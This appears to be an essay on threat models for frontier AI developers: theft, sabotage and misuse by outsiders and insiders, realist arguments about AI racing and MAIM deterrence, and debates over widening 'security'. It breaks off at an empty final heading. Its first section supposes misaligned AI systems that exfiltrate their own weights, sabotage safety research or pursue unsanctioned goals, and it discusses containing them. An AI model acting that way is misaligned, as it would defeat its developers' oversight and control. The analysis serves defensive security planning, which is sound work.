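# Threat models for advanced AI: outside attack, insider misuse and loss of control

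## What is protected, and the three sources of danger

A threat model is a written account of what someone wants to protect, from whom or what, what the attacker can do, and which dangers the account leaves out. Threat models are standard in computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models how a piece of data, a program, a machine or a wider environment could be attacked and defended.

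Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, need a threat model before they can decide how to guard their work. Unlike most things a company protects, an AI system that writes code and runs experiments inside the company may itself do damage there.

### What a developer has to protect

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, usually come first among the assets to protect. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, devoted *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to them alone. Weights can take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labour to produce, yet a thief can easily use them. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), their size helps the defender, because a frontier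 model fills terabytes and nobody can memorise it or read it out over the telephone.

Research know-how is much harder to protect than model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define it as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The knowledge sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at the team's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while stolen know-how helps a thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers build the next several.

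Training data is costly to collect and clean, and an attacker could tamper with it to compromise a model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, therefore counts a model's inputs among the critical assets. It also includes the model's outputs, because a rival could use them to reproduce the model's abilities.

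Computing power also needs protection, including the chips and the electricity and cooling that keep them running. An owner can lose it without losing any secret. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), points out that in very large training runs the failure of a single machine can set off a cascade that halts weeks of work.

Nobody could carry away the last two items on the list, which are the model's intended behaviour and the people whom AI systems can affect. A developer trains a model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and report its work honestly. Someone who secretly alters the model can leave the developer with a product that still runs but no longer behaves that way. A threat model that covers only what is inside the data centre also leaves out the people whom AI systems can affect, most of whom have no dealings with the developer.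 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent among the harms that criminals already do with AI, but add that nobody has good systematic data on how common these harms are.

### Losses, threats and risks

Security engineers sort losses into those of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can obtain the information. A developer can lose it without a break-in through distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Integrity means that nobody changes data or systems without permission. An attacker can violate it through data poisoning, which involves slipping corrupted examples into the training data and makes the finished model unreliable.

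Availability means the system works when its owner needs it. Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers who flood a model with requests designed to consume as much computation as possible, until the service slows or stops. Physical damage can cause longer outages. According to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China would probably delay the parts American operators needed to repair a sabotaged site, because it controls the industry that makes most of them.

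The vocabulary for such losses comes largely from NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a source of threat could exploit. Risk combines how likely the harmful event is with how much harm it would do. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a model's weights, and a maintenance account at the data centre has more access than it needs. The threat is that the service could copy the weights, the vulnerability is the account's excess access, and the risk depends on how likely the service is to succeed and what it could do with the model.

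NIST's definitions cover harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, as well as to the owner. They also cover accidents. In NIST's own example, a server goes offline, which could be caused by an outside attacker, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power cut. Each causes the same loss but has a different sensible precaution.

### Outsiders, insiders and AI systems

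Outsiders have no authorised access to the developer's systems, premises or staff-only information. In RAND's grading, they range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A customer of a public chatbot is also an outsider, because an account gives access to the product but not the systems behind it.

Insiders can do harm through access that the organisation gave them. Employees, contractors and administrators are the familiar cases, but senior executives are insiders too. Insiders can also do harm without malice. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under an official exception.

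The third source of danger is the AI system itself, when it acts against its developer. A model is misaligned if the goals it acts on differ from those its developer or user intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people temporarily or permanently cannot direct or stop the system and its effects. Guo and Tomlinson write that the autonomy of AI agents makes them "insiders" as well, and Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat". The comparison is natural because AI systems can have the same kind of access as human insiders. But much of what restrains human insiders, such as background checks and the fear of prison, has no obvious counterpart for software, so calling a model an insider doesn't settle whether it should be treated as one.

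The three sources also combine. A state can recruit an engineer. It can poison training data so that a model later works against the company that trained it, which is why Thiergart and colleagues write "misaligned or compromised". A misaligned model acts on goals its developer never meant to give it, while a compromised one acts on an attacker's goals. A security team may be unable to tell which it has from the model's behaviour alone.

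Threats differ in what is done as well as in who does it. Theft takes a copy of something and usually leaves the original in place. Sabotage damages, alters or stops the system. Misuse leaves the system in place and working, but turns it to a harmful or unauthorised purpose. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model then on limited release, through access that the company had provided to a contractor. They could use the model but did not get a copy of its weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented this.

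Each source of danger can do all three kinds of harm. The examples in this table are illustrations, not reported cases.

| | Theft | Sabotage | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A state copies the weights over a network | A criminal group poisons a public dataset | A fraudster writes scam messages with a public model |
| Insider | An engineer takes a training method to a rival | An administrator corrupts a training run | An executive turns an unreleased model to private ends |
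| AI system | The system copies its own weights to an outside machine | The system plants errors in safety research | The system spends computing power on a goal nobody gave it |

### One data centre, several designs

Take a single data centre that holds the weights of a frontier model, and let its owner fear one thing at a time.

An owner who fears outside thieves spends money on physical barriers and on restricting how data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues would cut the network off from the outside world, shield the rooms so that no radio signal escapes, and fit interlocking doors at every entrance. They would also put a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosure around the weights, so that the limit still holds if other defences fail. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so it would take about 93 days to send over a link that carries one million bits a second. A page of research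 notes would take a small fraction of a second, so the limit does almost nothing to protect know-how. The owner would also avoid shared data centres, where, according to Lawfare, an attacker can walk in, plant a spying device nearby or alter the hardware.

Most of this is little use against an administrator with a valid pass. An owner who worries about staff shifts spending to people and procedures: checks before hiring, graded levels of access, and approval from two people before anyone touches the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people present in the protected zone at all times. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, chose to keep human presence on site to a minimum, though they were concerned with states rather than staff. A site can follow both rules by having very few people present and never leaving any of them alone.

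An owner who fears the AI system itself has a different problem, because the system has to run inside the defences to be useful. Some of the earlier defences still help. A model that cannot send its weights out of the building cannot escape by that route, and Thiergart and colleagues expect a large overlap with the defences against states. Their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, although it does confine the experiments that AI models run to restricted machines, away from the weights. The owner would probably also want records of what the system does, human approval before consequential steps, and a reliable way to stop it. In the talk *Security*, however, the draft's lead author argues that no containment can hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, and that the purpose of strong containment is to gain time for better solutions.

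These designs also conflict with each other. Comer and Young accepted a data centre that works intermittently and with delays so that it could have no network connection. That trade-off makes sense against theft, but it sacrifices some of the availability that a saboteur wants to disrupt. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a site that runs finished models under strict guarantees of confidentiality and integrity, with restrictions that include fixed software, few connections and limited physical access. A company that wants its AI systems to do research by writing and running new code all day would find it very hard to work there.

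The building rules in the draft SL5 standard draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold secret information. Thiergart and colleagues write that the rules that apply depend on whether the owner is guarding only against theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also against sabotage, autonomy threats (dangers from the AI system's own actions) and theft of know-how. This could affect whether a building needs soundproofing, which does nothing to protect model weights, because the file is too large to read aloud, but does a good deal to protect a training method that two researchers are discussing.

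Buildings are also slow to change. The draft concentrates on facilities, hardware and organisational abilities that take years to put in place, and IAPS notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later. An owner who starts building now is choosing a threat model, even if no one has written it down, before the evidence on AI systems as a source of danger is complete.

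### The steps of the task

Practitioners disagree about where to start. Comer and Young begin with goals and the losses the owner cannot accept, and treat listing threats as a later, tactical step. This order has merit, because a team that begins with attackers tends to add controls to a general-purpose design, an approach in which Comer and Young see limited upside. But their brief, to secure a data centre against loss from a "nation-state threat actor", already specified the attacker. It seems best to settle the assets and the unacceptable losses early, and to state the choice of attacker explicitly.

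NIST describes risk management as a cycle of framing, assessing, responding and monitoring. For an advanced AI system, that work comes to five steps.

1. Settle the scope. The owner decides whose security counts and which losses matter, and states what is left out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for instance, limit themselves largely to confidentiality, while Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its power and cooling plant, and personnel to a separate effort.
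2. Judge the threats. This takes a common standard for likelihood and harm, so that a foreign intelligence service and a misaligned model can appear on the same list.
3. Examine each source. Outsiders, insiders and AI systems have left different kinds of evidence, and some of it is much thinner than the rest.
4. Choose. No owner can afford every defence, and the data centre shows that some defences conflict.
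5. Check that the protections in place match the threats chosen, and check again when the models, the staff or the attackers change. NIST's guide treats every risk assessment as valid only for a limited time.

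## The realist idea of security and what it says about advanced AI

The owner of a threat model has to decide whose security counts in order to set its scope. Scholars call the person, group or thing whose security is at issue the *referent*. In the study of war and foreign policy, the traditional referent is the state. That choice rests mainly on realism, a family of theories that explains world politics by states seeking power or safety with no authority above them. Realism gives AI developers reasons to expect that foreign governments, including those with no plans to attack anyone, will try to steal or wreck the most capable systems.

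### States with no protector

Modern realism owes a great deal to the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz and his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. Waltz assumes that the international system is anarchic and that states seek to survive. Anarchy here means only that no government stands above the states. A state under attack has no police to call and cannot count on others for help, so it must look after itself, which Waltz calls self-help. If one state grows too strong, the others arm themselves or join forces against it.

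John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is more pessimistic. In the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer lists five assumptions behind *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001):

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some means of attacking others.
3. No state can be sure what the others intend.
4. Every state wants to survive.
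5. Great powers act rationally and think strategically.

None of these assumptions makes any state aggressive, but a state that cannot rule out an attack and cannot call for help is safest when it is much stronger than its neighbours. It therefore has reason to take every good opportunity to gain power, up to dominating its region. This argument is called offensive realism. Waltz expects less aggression, because other great powers will join forces against one that seeks too much power. Defensive realists such as Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera go further and argue that war is hardly ever worthwhile.

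Mearsheimer's version depends heavily on uncertainty about intentions. If all states wanted only to survive, and all knew this about each other, none would have reason to fear the others. Even good evidence of peaceful intentions goes out of date. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders who are committed to the existing order cannot bind their successors to it.

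Mearsheimer (2026) still describes great-power competition as endemic in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, which traces it over the past 226 years. India's World's summary of the article, published under the same title, quotes him as saying, "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete."

### Military force and an ambiguous symbol

Realists usually take security to mean protection against armed attack. Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, defined the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Walt accepted that states face other dangers but thought military ones were usually the most serious. Some writers wanted the field to include poverty, AIDS, drug abuse and environmental hazards. Walt replied that pollution, child abuse and recessions would then count as security threats, and that such a broad field would lose its coherence and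 make each of these problems harder to solve. Advocates of a broader definition reject this restriction to military force.

Walt's definition covers some AI dangers and leaves out others that may be just as serious. It clearly covers a missile strike on a data centre. It also covers the theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service, if the stolen model could strengthen an army or bring a war closer. It excludes fraud committed with a public chatbot, however many people lose money. A misaligned system that escapes its developer's control is a hard case, because it might do as much damage as a war even though no state had threatened or used force. Walt was defining an academic field, and a developer doesn't have to keep to his limits. But his worry about defining security too broadly still applies, since a threat model that lists every possible harm is little help in deciding what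 to spend money on.

Arnold Wolfers, a scholar close to realism, had warned much earlier that even the narrow idea of security is ambiguous. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Wolfers (1952) feared that the phrase let everyone "label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name". He distinguished objective security, the absence of threats to values a nation already holds, from subjective security, the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees because it felt exceptionally exposed, while other members of the League of Nations suspected that the French were exaggerating. Wolfers guessed that the nations most sensitive to threats are those that have recently been attacked and those that suddenly meet danger after a long period of safety.

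Wolfers also thought that a nation can pursue too much security. Each increase in security requires giving up something else of value, and at some point the gain is no longer worth the sacrifice. So an official who says that national security requires locked-down AI laboratories still has to say which values the laboratories put at risk, who threatens those values, how much protection is enough and what the country should give up for it.

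### From realism to theft, sabotage and racing

The classic realist texts are not about AI, but their argument transfers to it easily.

1. Advanced AI will give the state that controls it far more power, perhaps enough to dominate the others.
2. No authority above states can stop it from using that power.
3. Rivals cannot be sure how it would use the power, now or under a later government.
4. States put their survival first and choose their means rationally.

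It follows that rivals will not sit and watch. They will steal the leader's technology, sabotage its projects or race to build their own.

The second premise is hard to dispute, at least for great powers. The first depends on facts about AI that can't be derived from a theory of world politics. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses the possibility of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its owner could dominate everyone else. If leads in AI turn out to be small or brief, the pressure on rivals is much weaker. Waltz's balancing could also help, because other states might combine against a leader before it became dominant. But alliances and armies take time to build, and AI might advance too fast for states to build them.

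Realists disagree about the third premise. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, offensive realists hold that states cannot know each other's motives, while defensive realists think a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture. Not all realists accept the fourth premise either. Waltz says he does not assume that states are rational. Wolfers thought that the survival of major powers had rarely been at stake, and he cited heated parliamentary debates over arms spending as evidence that nations do not put safety above everything else.

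Someone who accepts all four premises still does not know which threat to prepare for. A government stealing a rival's weights wants the rival's project to do well, at least until the theft is complete, whereas a saboteur wants it to fail, so the two threats require different defences. The argument also overlooks an option that might be better for everyone, which is for all sides to hold back.

### Why cautious states may still race

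Robert Jervis used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to explain how states can fail to hold back even when they all want to. If the hunters all cooperate, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit instead, that hunter eats a little and the rest get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate has reason to chase the rabbit.

Suppose two states can each either restrain their AI development or race. Both think racing is dangerous, so each values mutual restraint most, at 4. Racing while the other holds back is worth 3, a race between both is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 1. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

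Now suppose the state comes to believe that a rival with advanced AI could destroy it, so the value of holding back alone drops from 1 to −7. Restraint is then the better choice only when *p* is above nine tenths. Both states still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, but each must now be almost certain that the other will hold back.

Jervis considered this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the problem. It was central to the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe almost certain. If a state would rather win alone than share restraint, the situation becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is worse because the only rational move in a single round is to race. Warnings that AI may escape human control could move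 governments' preferences back towards those of the stag hunt, since winning is worth little if it ends in loss of control.

The *security dilemma* is that many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. Jervis contrasts this with life within a country, where people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off Germany's colonies, whatever Britain intended.

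The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. On the first, Jervis asks whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more or less than a dollar of the other side's offence, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait. Together, the two factors give the four situations in this table, which follows Jervis.

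| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states may find policies that suit them all |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case, although the technology of the time favoured defence. Military leaders believed that a quick attack would win, and acted on that belief until trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. A widespread belief that the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest could likewise cause a race, even if the belief is false.

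Advanced AI probably belongs in the upper row of the table. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or attack someone else's machines, and an outsider cannot easily tell which the owner intends. The column is harder to settle because there are two contests. One is between a laboratory and the people trying to steal from it or damage it, and the other is between states once one of them has a much better model. Stronger laboratory security helps the defender in the first contest, but it may also let a state prepare undisturbed for an attack in the second.

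### A hardened laboratory

Suppose a state orders its leading AI laboratories to disconnect from outside networks, shield their buildings and screen their staff. A rival's intelligence service notices the construction, then sees that well-known researchers have stopped publishing, and has to guess why.

The state may simply fear theft. It may be hiding a project it means to use against the rival, or it may expect sabotage because it knows its plans would provoke the rival. It may also be worried about its own AI systems. All of these motives lead to much the same security measures. The draft SL5 standard expects overlap between measures that keep spies out and measures that contain a dangerous AI system, so a building designed for either purpose would look much the same from outside.

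The new defences stop a rival from stealing, which would not in itself make it less safe, but they also stop it from seeing what the laboratories are doing and from interfering. Jervis observed that when a state becomes invulnerable because it is so powerful, others hold "few hostages for its good behavior". The rival may therefore speed up its own programme, harden its own laboratories, or hurry to recruit an engineer before the defences are in place. Any of these responses would persuade the state that it had been right to take precautions. Wolfers described the same vicious circle and traced it to the fact that others cannot reliably distinguish power to resist from power to attack.

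The state could try to reassure its rival, but *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* points out that demonstrating peaceful motives often requires a state to make itself more vulnerable to an aggressor. With advanced AI, that might mean admitting foreign inspectors, and an inspector who understands the work well enough to check it can also remember a training method and take it home.

The state might give up less by letting the rival verify only how many chips it has and how much electricity they use, while keeping the weights and the research secret. Jervis describes a favourable precedent in submarine-launched missiles. Neither side's submarine missiles could destroy the other's, so each side could decide how many to build without reacting to every increase. A count of chips is less reassuring, because it shows how much a state can train but not what it is training or why.

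Wolfers advised governments in such cases to build enough power to resist an attack while also reducing the other side's reasons to attack. Only strength works against an opponent set on attack, but building it up merely creates fear in one that would never attack, and a government rarely knows which it faces. The state with the new laboratories would therefore guard the weights closely and also offer its rival something, such as agreed limits on the most dangerous projects.

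### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rather rely on the laboratories' vulnerability to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this realist reasoning, a state fears a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival might succeed and gain a decisive advantage, or might lose control of what it builds. Either fear is a reason to stop the project, and AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. If each state expects the others to sabotage such a bid, none has much to gain from making one.

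*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalating series of possible actions, from cyberattacks and poisoning models to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. States might never have to act, because the threat could be enough to make them police themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They present MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist between major powers whether or not anyone chooses it, and suggest ways to keep it stable. They contrast it with proposals to seize a monopoly through superintelligence.

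The nuclear comparison is imperfect. In Jervis's account, nuclear deterrence works because each side can protect enough weapons to retaliate, so neither gains by striking first or has to match every increase in the other's arsenal. Under MAIM, the project itself is vulnerable. That makes it more like the unprotected missiles Jervis worried about, which their owners must use before an enemy destroys them. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to finish its project quickly and in secret.

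According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing and being able to sabotage it. Seeing it may be difficult because better research methods, unlike large data centres, are not hard to hide. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given result was halving about every eight months. At that rate, better methods cut the computing needed to an eighth in two years, and a rival that only counted chips would miss this progress.

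Self-policing also requires states to know what counts as provocation. A nuclear test explosion happens at a specific time and place, but AI abilities grow from one training run to the next, so two governments could sincerely disagree about which run went too far. A government might attack a harmless project by acting too early, or wait until it is too late. The ladder helps somewhat, because a government can match its response to how sure it is, beginning with a cyberattack. But the victim of a mistaken cyberattack may still retaliate.

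The most serious objection to deterrence is the risk of military escalation. *Against racing to AGI* raises this objection while accepting that deterrence would prevent an AI race and slow down both sides. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and argue that MAIM can prevent escalation "if carefully maintained". Their answer assumes that the milder options remain available, but *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If laboratories also became highly resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

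This creates a conflict with the developer's own interests, since the defences that stop a foreign thief also stop many foreign saboteurs. The conflict is only partial, because MAIM depends on rivals being able to interrupt a laboratory's work (a weakness in availability), not on their being able to copy its weights (a weakness in confidentiality). A developer could secure its weights and still depend on exposed power lines. But cutting power lines is already a physical attack, so this would not restore the gentler options. A developer also could not leave its networks open for deterrence without letting in criminals and thieves.

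There is some historical precedent for the lower part of the ladder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. However, Germany was already at war with its saboteurs, and neither Iran nor North Korea could strike back on the scale of a great power. Wolfers, writing in 1952, could find no country that had started a preventive war for security, unless Hitler's attacks counted. These cases make a covert cyberattack on a rival's AI project quite believable, but they are poor evidence that a government would fire missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

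Walt's criticism of the first nuclear strategists applies here too. The strategists had almost no historical record to work from, so they relied on game theory and analogies. They assumed a hostile aggressor and paid little attention to diplomacy or domestic politics. Arguments about MAIM rest on a similar mixture of deduction and analogy, and the full arrangement has not yet been tested.

### Companies, staff and AI systems inside the state

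This section has so far described the state as a single actor that decides to harden "its" laboratories, but private companies run many of them. A company decides how much to spend on security, whom to hire and what to publish, and its commercial interests may differ from the government's. Glenn Snyder raised the general problem in *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of Mearsheimer's 2001 book. He praised the book as "a major theoretical advance" but thought it neglected institutions and domestic politics.

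Realists can reasonably reply that their theory still applies. In the 2006 interview, Mearsheimer readily admits that a simple theory leaves out some things that matter a lot, but thinks it can still explain a good deal of what great powers do. Waltz concedes in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed. But private ownership of AI laboratories does not change the condition that matters most to him, the absence of a government above states. A realist would also expect governments to take charge of the laboratories once they believed national survival depended on them.

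American data centres do not seem to fit that expectation. A report covered in TIME described every AI data centre as vulnerable to Chinese espionage. If the first premise is right and advanced AI is decisive, a rational great power should not have left them vulnerable. Mearsheimer accepts that strategically foolish behaviour contradicts offensive realism. Waltz would assign such behaviour to a separate theory of foreign policy, which Mearsheimer calls an "escape hatch". Perhaps American leaders did not believe that AI was decisive, or perhaps they did but could not get companies and agencies to act. Finding out which explanation is right requires looking at what happened inside the state.

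Neoclassical realism, a later branch of realism, starts with pressure from other states but also asks how leaders perceive that pressure and whether their institutions can respond to it. Some defensive realists had already moved in this direction. Barry Posen drew on the study of organisations, Jack Snyder on types of domestic regime and Van Evera on militarism. Applied to AI, the approach raises questions such as whether officials understand what the laboratories are building and whether they have the legal power to impose security rules. Because of such differences, two governments facing the same rival could protect their laboratories very differently.

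Realism has more trouble explaining the actions of individual staff. When an engineer sells a training method to a foreign government, realism explains why the government wanted to buy it, but not why this engineer agreed when a colleague would have refused. An executive who uses an unreleased model for private purposes may have no connection with a foreign state.

AI systems that act against their developers fall even further outside the theory. Realists can treat them as something governments fear, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a rival's misaligned AI among the motives for sabotage. But a model that plants errors in its developer's safety research would be dangerous even if the world had only one state.

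## Civilian harms and the case for a wider idea of security

A criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam messages usually doesn't work for a government, and when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, there may be no enemy. In realist theory, threats come from rivalry between states, so the theory gives a developer no reason to include either case in a threat model. Other ideas of security, which grew out of dissatisfaction with Cold War defence policy, do provide reasons. They raise the question of whether an AI developer should list harms that involve neither an army nor a foreign enemy alongside theft and sabotage.

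### The case for widening

The American scholar Richard Ullman made the best-known early case for a wider idea of security in *Redefining Security* (1983). He argued that a government that thinks about security only in military terms will overlook dangers that could hurt its people more than a foreign army would. Under his definition, which Florini and Simmons (1998) quote in *The New Security Thinking*, an event threatens national security if it could drastically worsen the lives of a country's inhabitants within a fairly short time, or significantly narrow the choices open to the government or to private people and organisations. Ullman had in mind resource shortages, fast-growing cities that strain weak governments, and pressure to migrate.

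This definition does not require an attacker. A wave of AI-assisted break-ins that closed hospitals for a month would qualify, and so would a flaw in a widely used AI system that had the same effect. Fraud that grew by a few per cent a year probably would not, even if it cost more in the end, because it would be neither drastic nor quick.

The dispute over the word "security" was also about money. Florini and Simmons observe that people often use the word to mean whatever deserves the state's time, attention and money. During the Cold War, the US National Security Council dealt largely with military issues, and the United States allocated much of its development aid on geopolitical grounds. If realism described the world badly, policies based on it could make people less safe by sending resources to the wrong places. On a smaller scale, a harm that a developer's security team doesn't count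 as a threat may have no budget and nobody in charge of it.

In 1994 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) proposed *human security*, which focuses on the individual. It means safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden disruptions to daily life. UNDP grouped the threats under seven headings: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. It argued that most people worry more about their jobs and the safety of their streets than about a world catastrophe. It also argued for acting early, estimating that HIV/AIDS cost roughly $240 billion during the 1980s and that a few billion spent on primary health care and family planning education could have helped contain it.

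UNDP's headings are broad enough to cover almost any harm, including those from AI. Fraud, for instance, damages economic security, and bad medical advice damages health security. *What Is Human Security?* says that such a broad idea may help advocates but has limited use in policy analysis and has rarely guided research. A concept that also covers hunger, unemployment and torture is too broad to help a developer decide which of two AI harms to deal with first.

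Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde looked for a wider definition of security that would still exclude some harms. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* kept the traditional link between security and survival, but included threats to survival in five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Most AI-assisted fraud would not count as a security threat under this definition, however common it became, because it would not threaten the survival of a country or community. An attack that stopped a country's banks from making payments might count.

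### What happens when officials call something a security matter

The same book describes how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, a process it calls *securitization*. Someone with authority, often a government, presents the issue as a matter of life and death for something people value. If the audience accepts this, the government can take emergency measures that the usual rules would forbid.

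Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* explained the idea in 1995 by comparing it to a promise. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising. In the same way, an official who calls something a security problem is claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

Securitization theory also serves as a warning, because people in power can use the security label to take control of an issue. A government that declared deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) a threat to national security might demand users' private conversations from AI companies, which an ordinary consumer-protection law would probably not let it do. If a company's managers classify complaints about a chatbot's effect on children as a security matter, they can likewise restrict who sees the evidence.

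Wæver therefore cautiously supported widening. He accepted new kinds of threat, including economic ones, if they could undermine a state's sovereignty as a lost war can. But he opposed adding new referents, the people or things to be secured. He thought that once every individual's security counts, "security" comes to mean everything politically desirable. By that standard, UNDP was wrong to extend the idea to individuals.

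### Objections to the label

Walt objected that a field covering every hazard would lose its coherence, but he agreed that non-military problems deserve sustained attention from scholars and policymakers, and that military power does not guarantee well-being. He argued that the existence of other hazards doesn't remove the danger of war, which still needs its own specialists. *Critique of Renaissance of Security Studies* replies that Walt answered the question of what security is without properly asking it. Under Walt's definition, some serious problems could enter the field only indirectly, as contributors to war between states.

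Ullman later moved some way towards Walt's view. In 1995, as Florini and Simmons report, he wrote that if "national security" covered every serious and urgent threat, people would soon need another term for the threat from foreign armies. By then he thought that calling something a national security problem achieves nothing "except obfuscation" when armed force is unlikely to be part of the solution.

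Daniel Deudney, who published his argument in 1990 and a shorter version in 1991, thought that the label could make civilian problems worse. He was writing about the environment, which he compared with military violence in four respects:

- **Type of threat.** Disease, ageing and accidents kill people all the time, and nobody calls them threats to security.
- **Scope.** Pollution often ignores borders, and most of those who cause it live in the same country as their victims.
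- **Intention.** States plan wars, while environmental damage is mostly a side effect of other activities.
- **Organisations.** Armies are secretive and hierarchical, and they train people to destroy. Environmental repair needs changes from almost everyone, including farmers and builders.

Campaigners liked the language of security because it creates urgency. Deudney doubted the urgency would last, and thought crash programmes are often bad. His example was the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which produced a failed plan for synthetic fuels and a very complicated system of price controls. He also worried that thinking in terms of security leads people to look for an enemy abroad. Americans, for example, might come to care more about deforestation in Brazil than about centuries of it in North America.

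There is some evidence that a civilian problem can be addressed effectively without being called a security threat. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports the scholar Marc Levy's view that the American response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s was effective partly because people saw it as a public health and chemical hazard. Treating it as a security threat might have drawn more attention to the costs of acting. This is one reading of one case, but it counts against the assumption that people will take a problem seriously only if it is a security problem.

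Deudney's objections apply to some AI harms much better than to others. Fraud is intentional, and fraudsters change their methods when a defence works, so people trained to think about adversaries can help. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions is much more like pollution. The harm is a side effect of a product sold for other purposes, and the remedy is to change the product. A security team looking for an enemy would waste its time, and its habit of secrecy could do damage because outside doctors and researchers need to see what went wrong.

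Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, argued that the two camps disagree less about the concept than they think. He defined security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", where acquired values are things people already have and want to keep. He chose this wording to include dangers that have no attacker. Building codes, for example, provide security because they make earthquake damage less likely, even though they don't make earthquakes less likely. Under this definition, economic, environmental and military security are forms of the same thing. People who argue over the definition mostly disagree about whose values to protect and how large the various dangers are.

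Baldwin also criticised definitions of security that count only important threats. Ullman included only "drastic" and "significant" threats, so by definition no threat to national security could be minor. Like Walt, Baldwin worried that if security covers every value a state has, it becomes almost the same as the national interest and no longer helps anyone choose between goals.

This seems the most useful position for a developer, who can leave the meaning of "security" to scholars and decide whose losses count and who deals with each cause of loss. Losses to people outside the company should count, as they do in NIST's definition of risk, because otherwise the developer will protect only its own property. The threat model is the security team's working document, so it should include harms to the public that someone causes on purpose, or that an AI system causes by acting against its developer.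 It should list the remaining harms as out of scope and say which other team is responsible for them.

### The record so far

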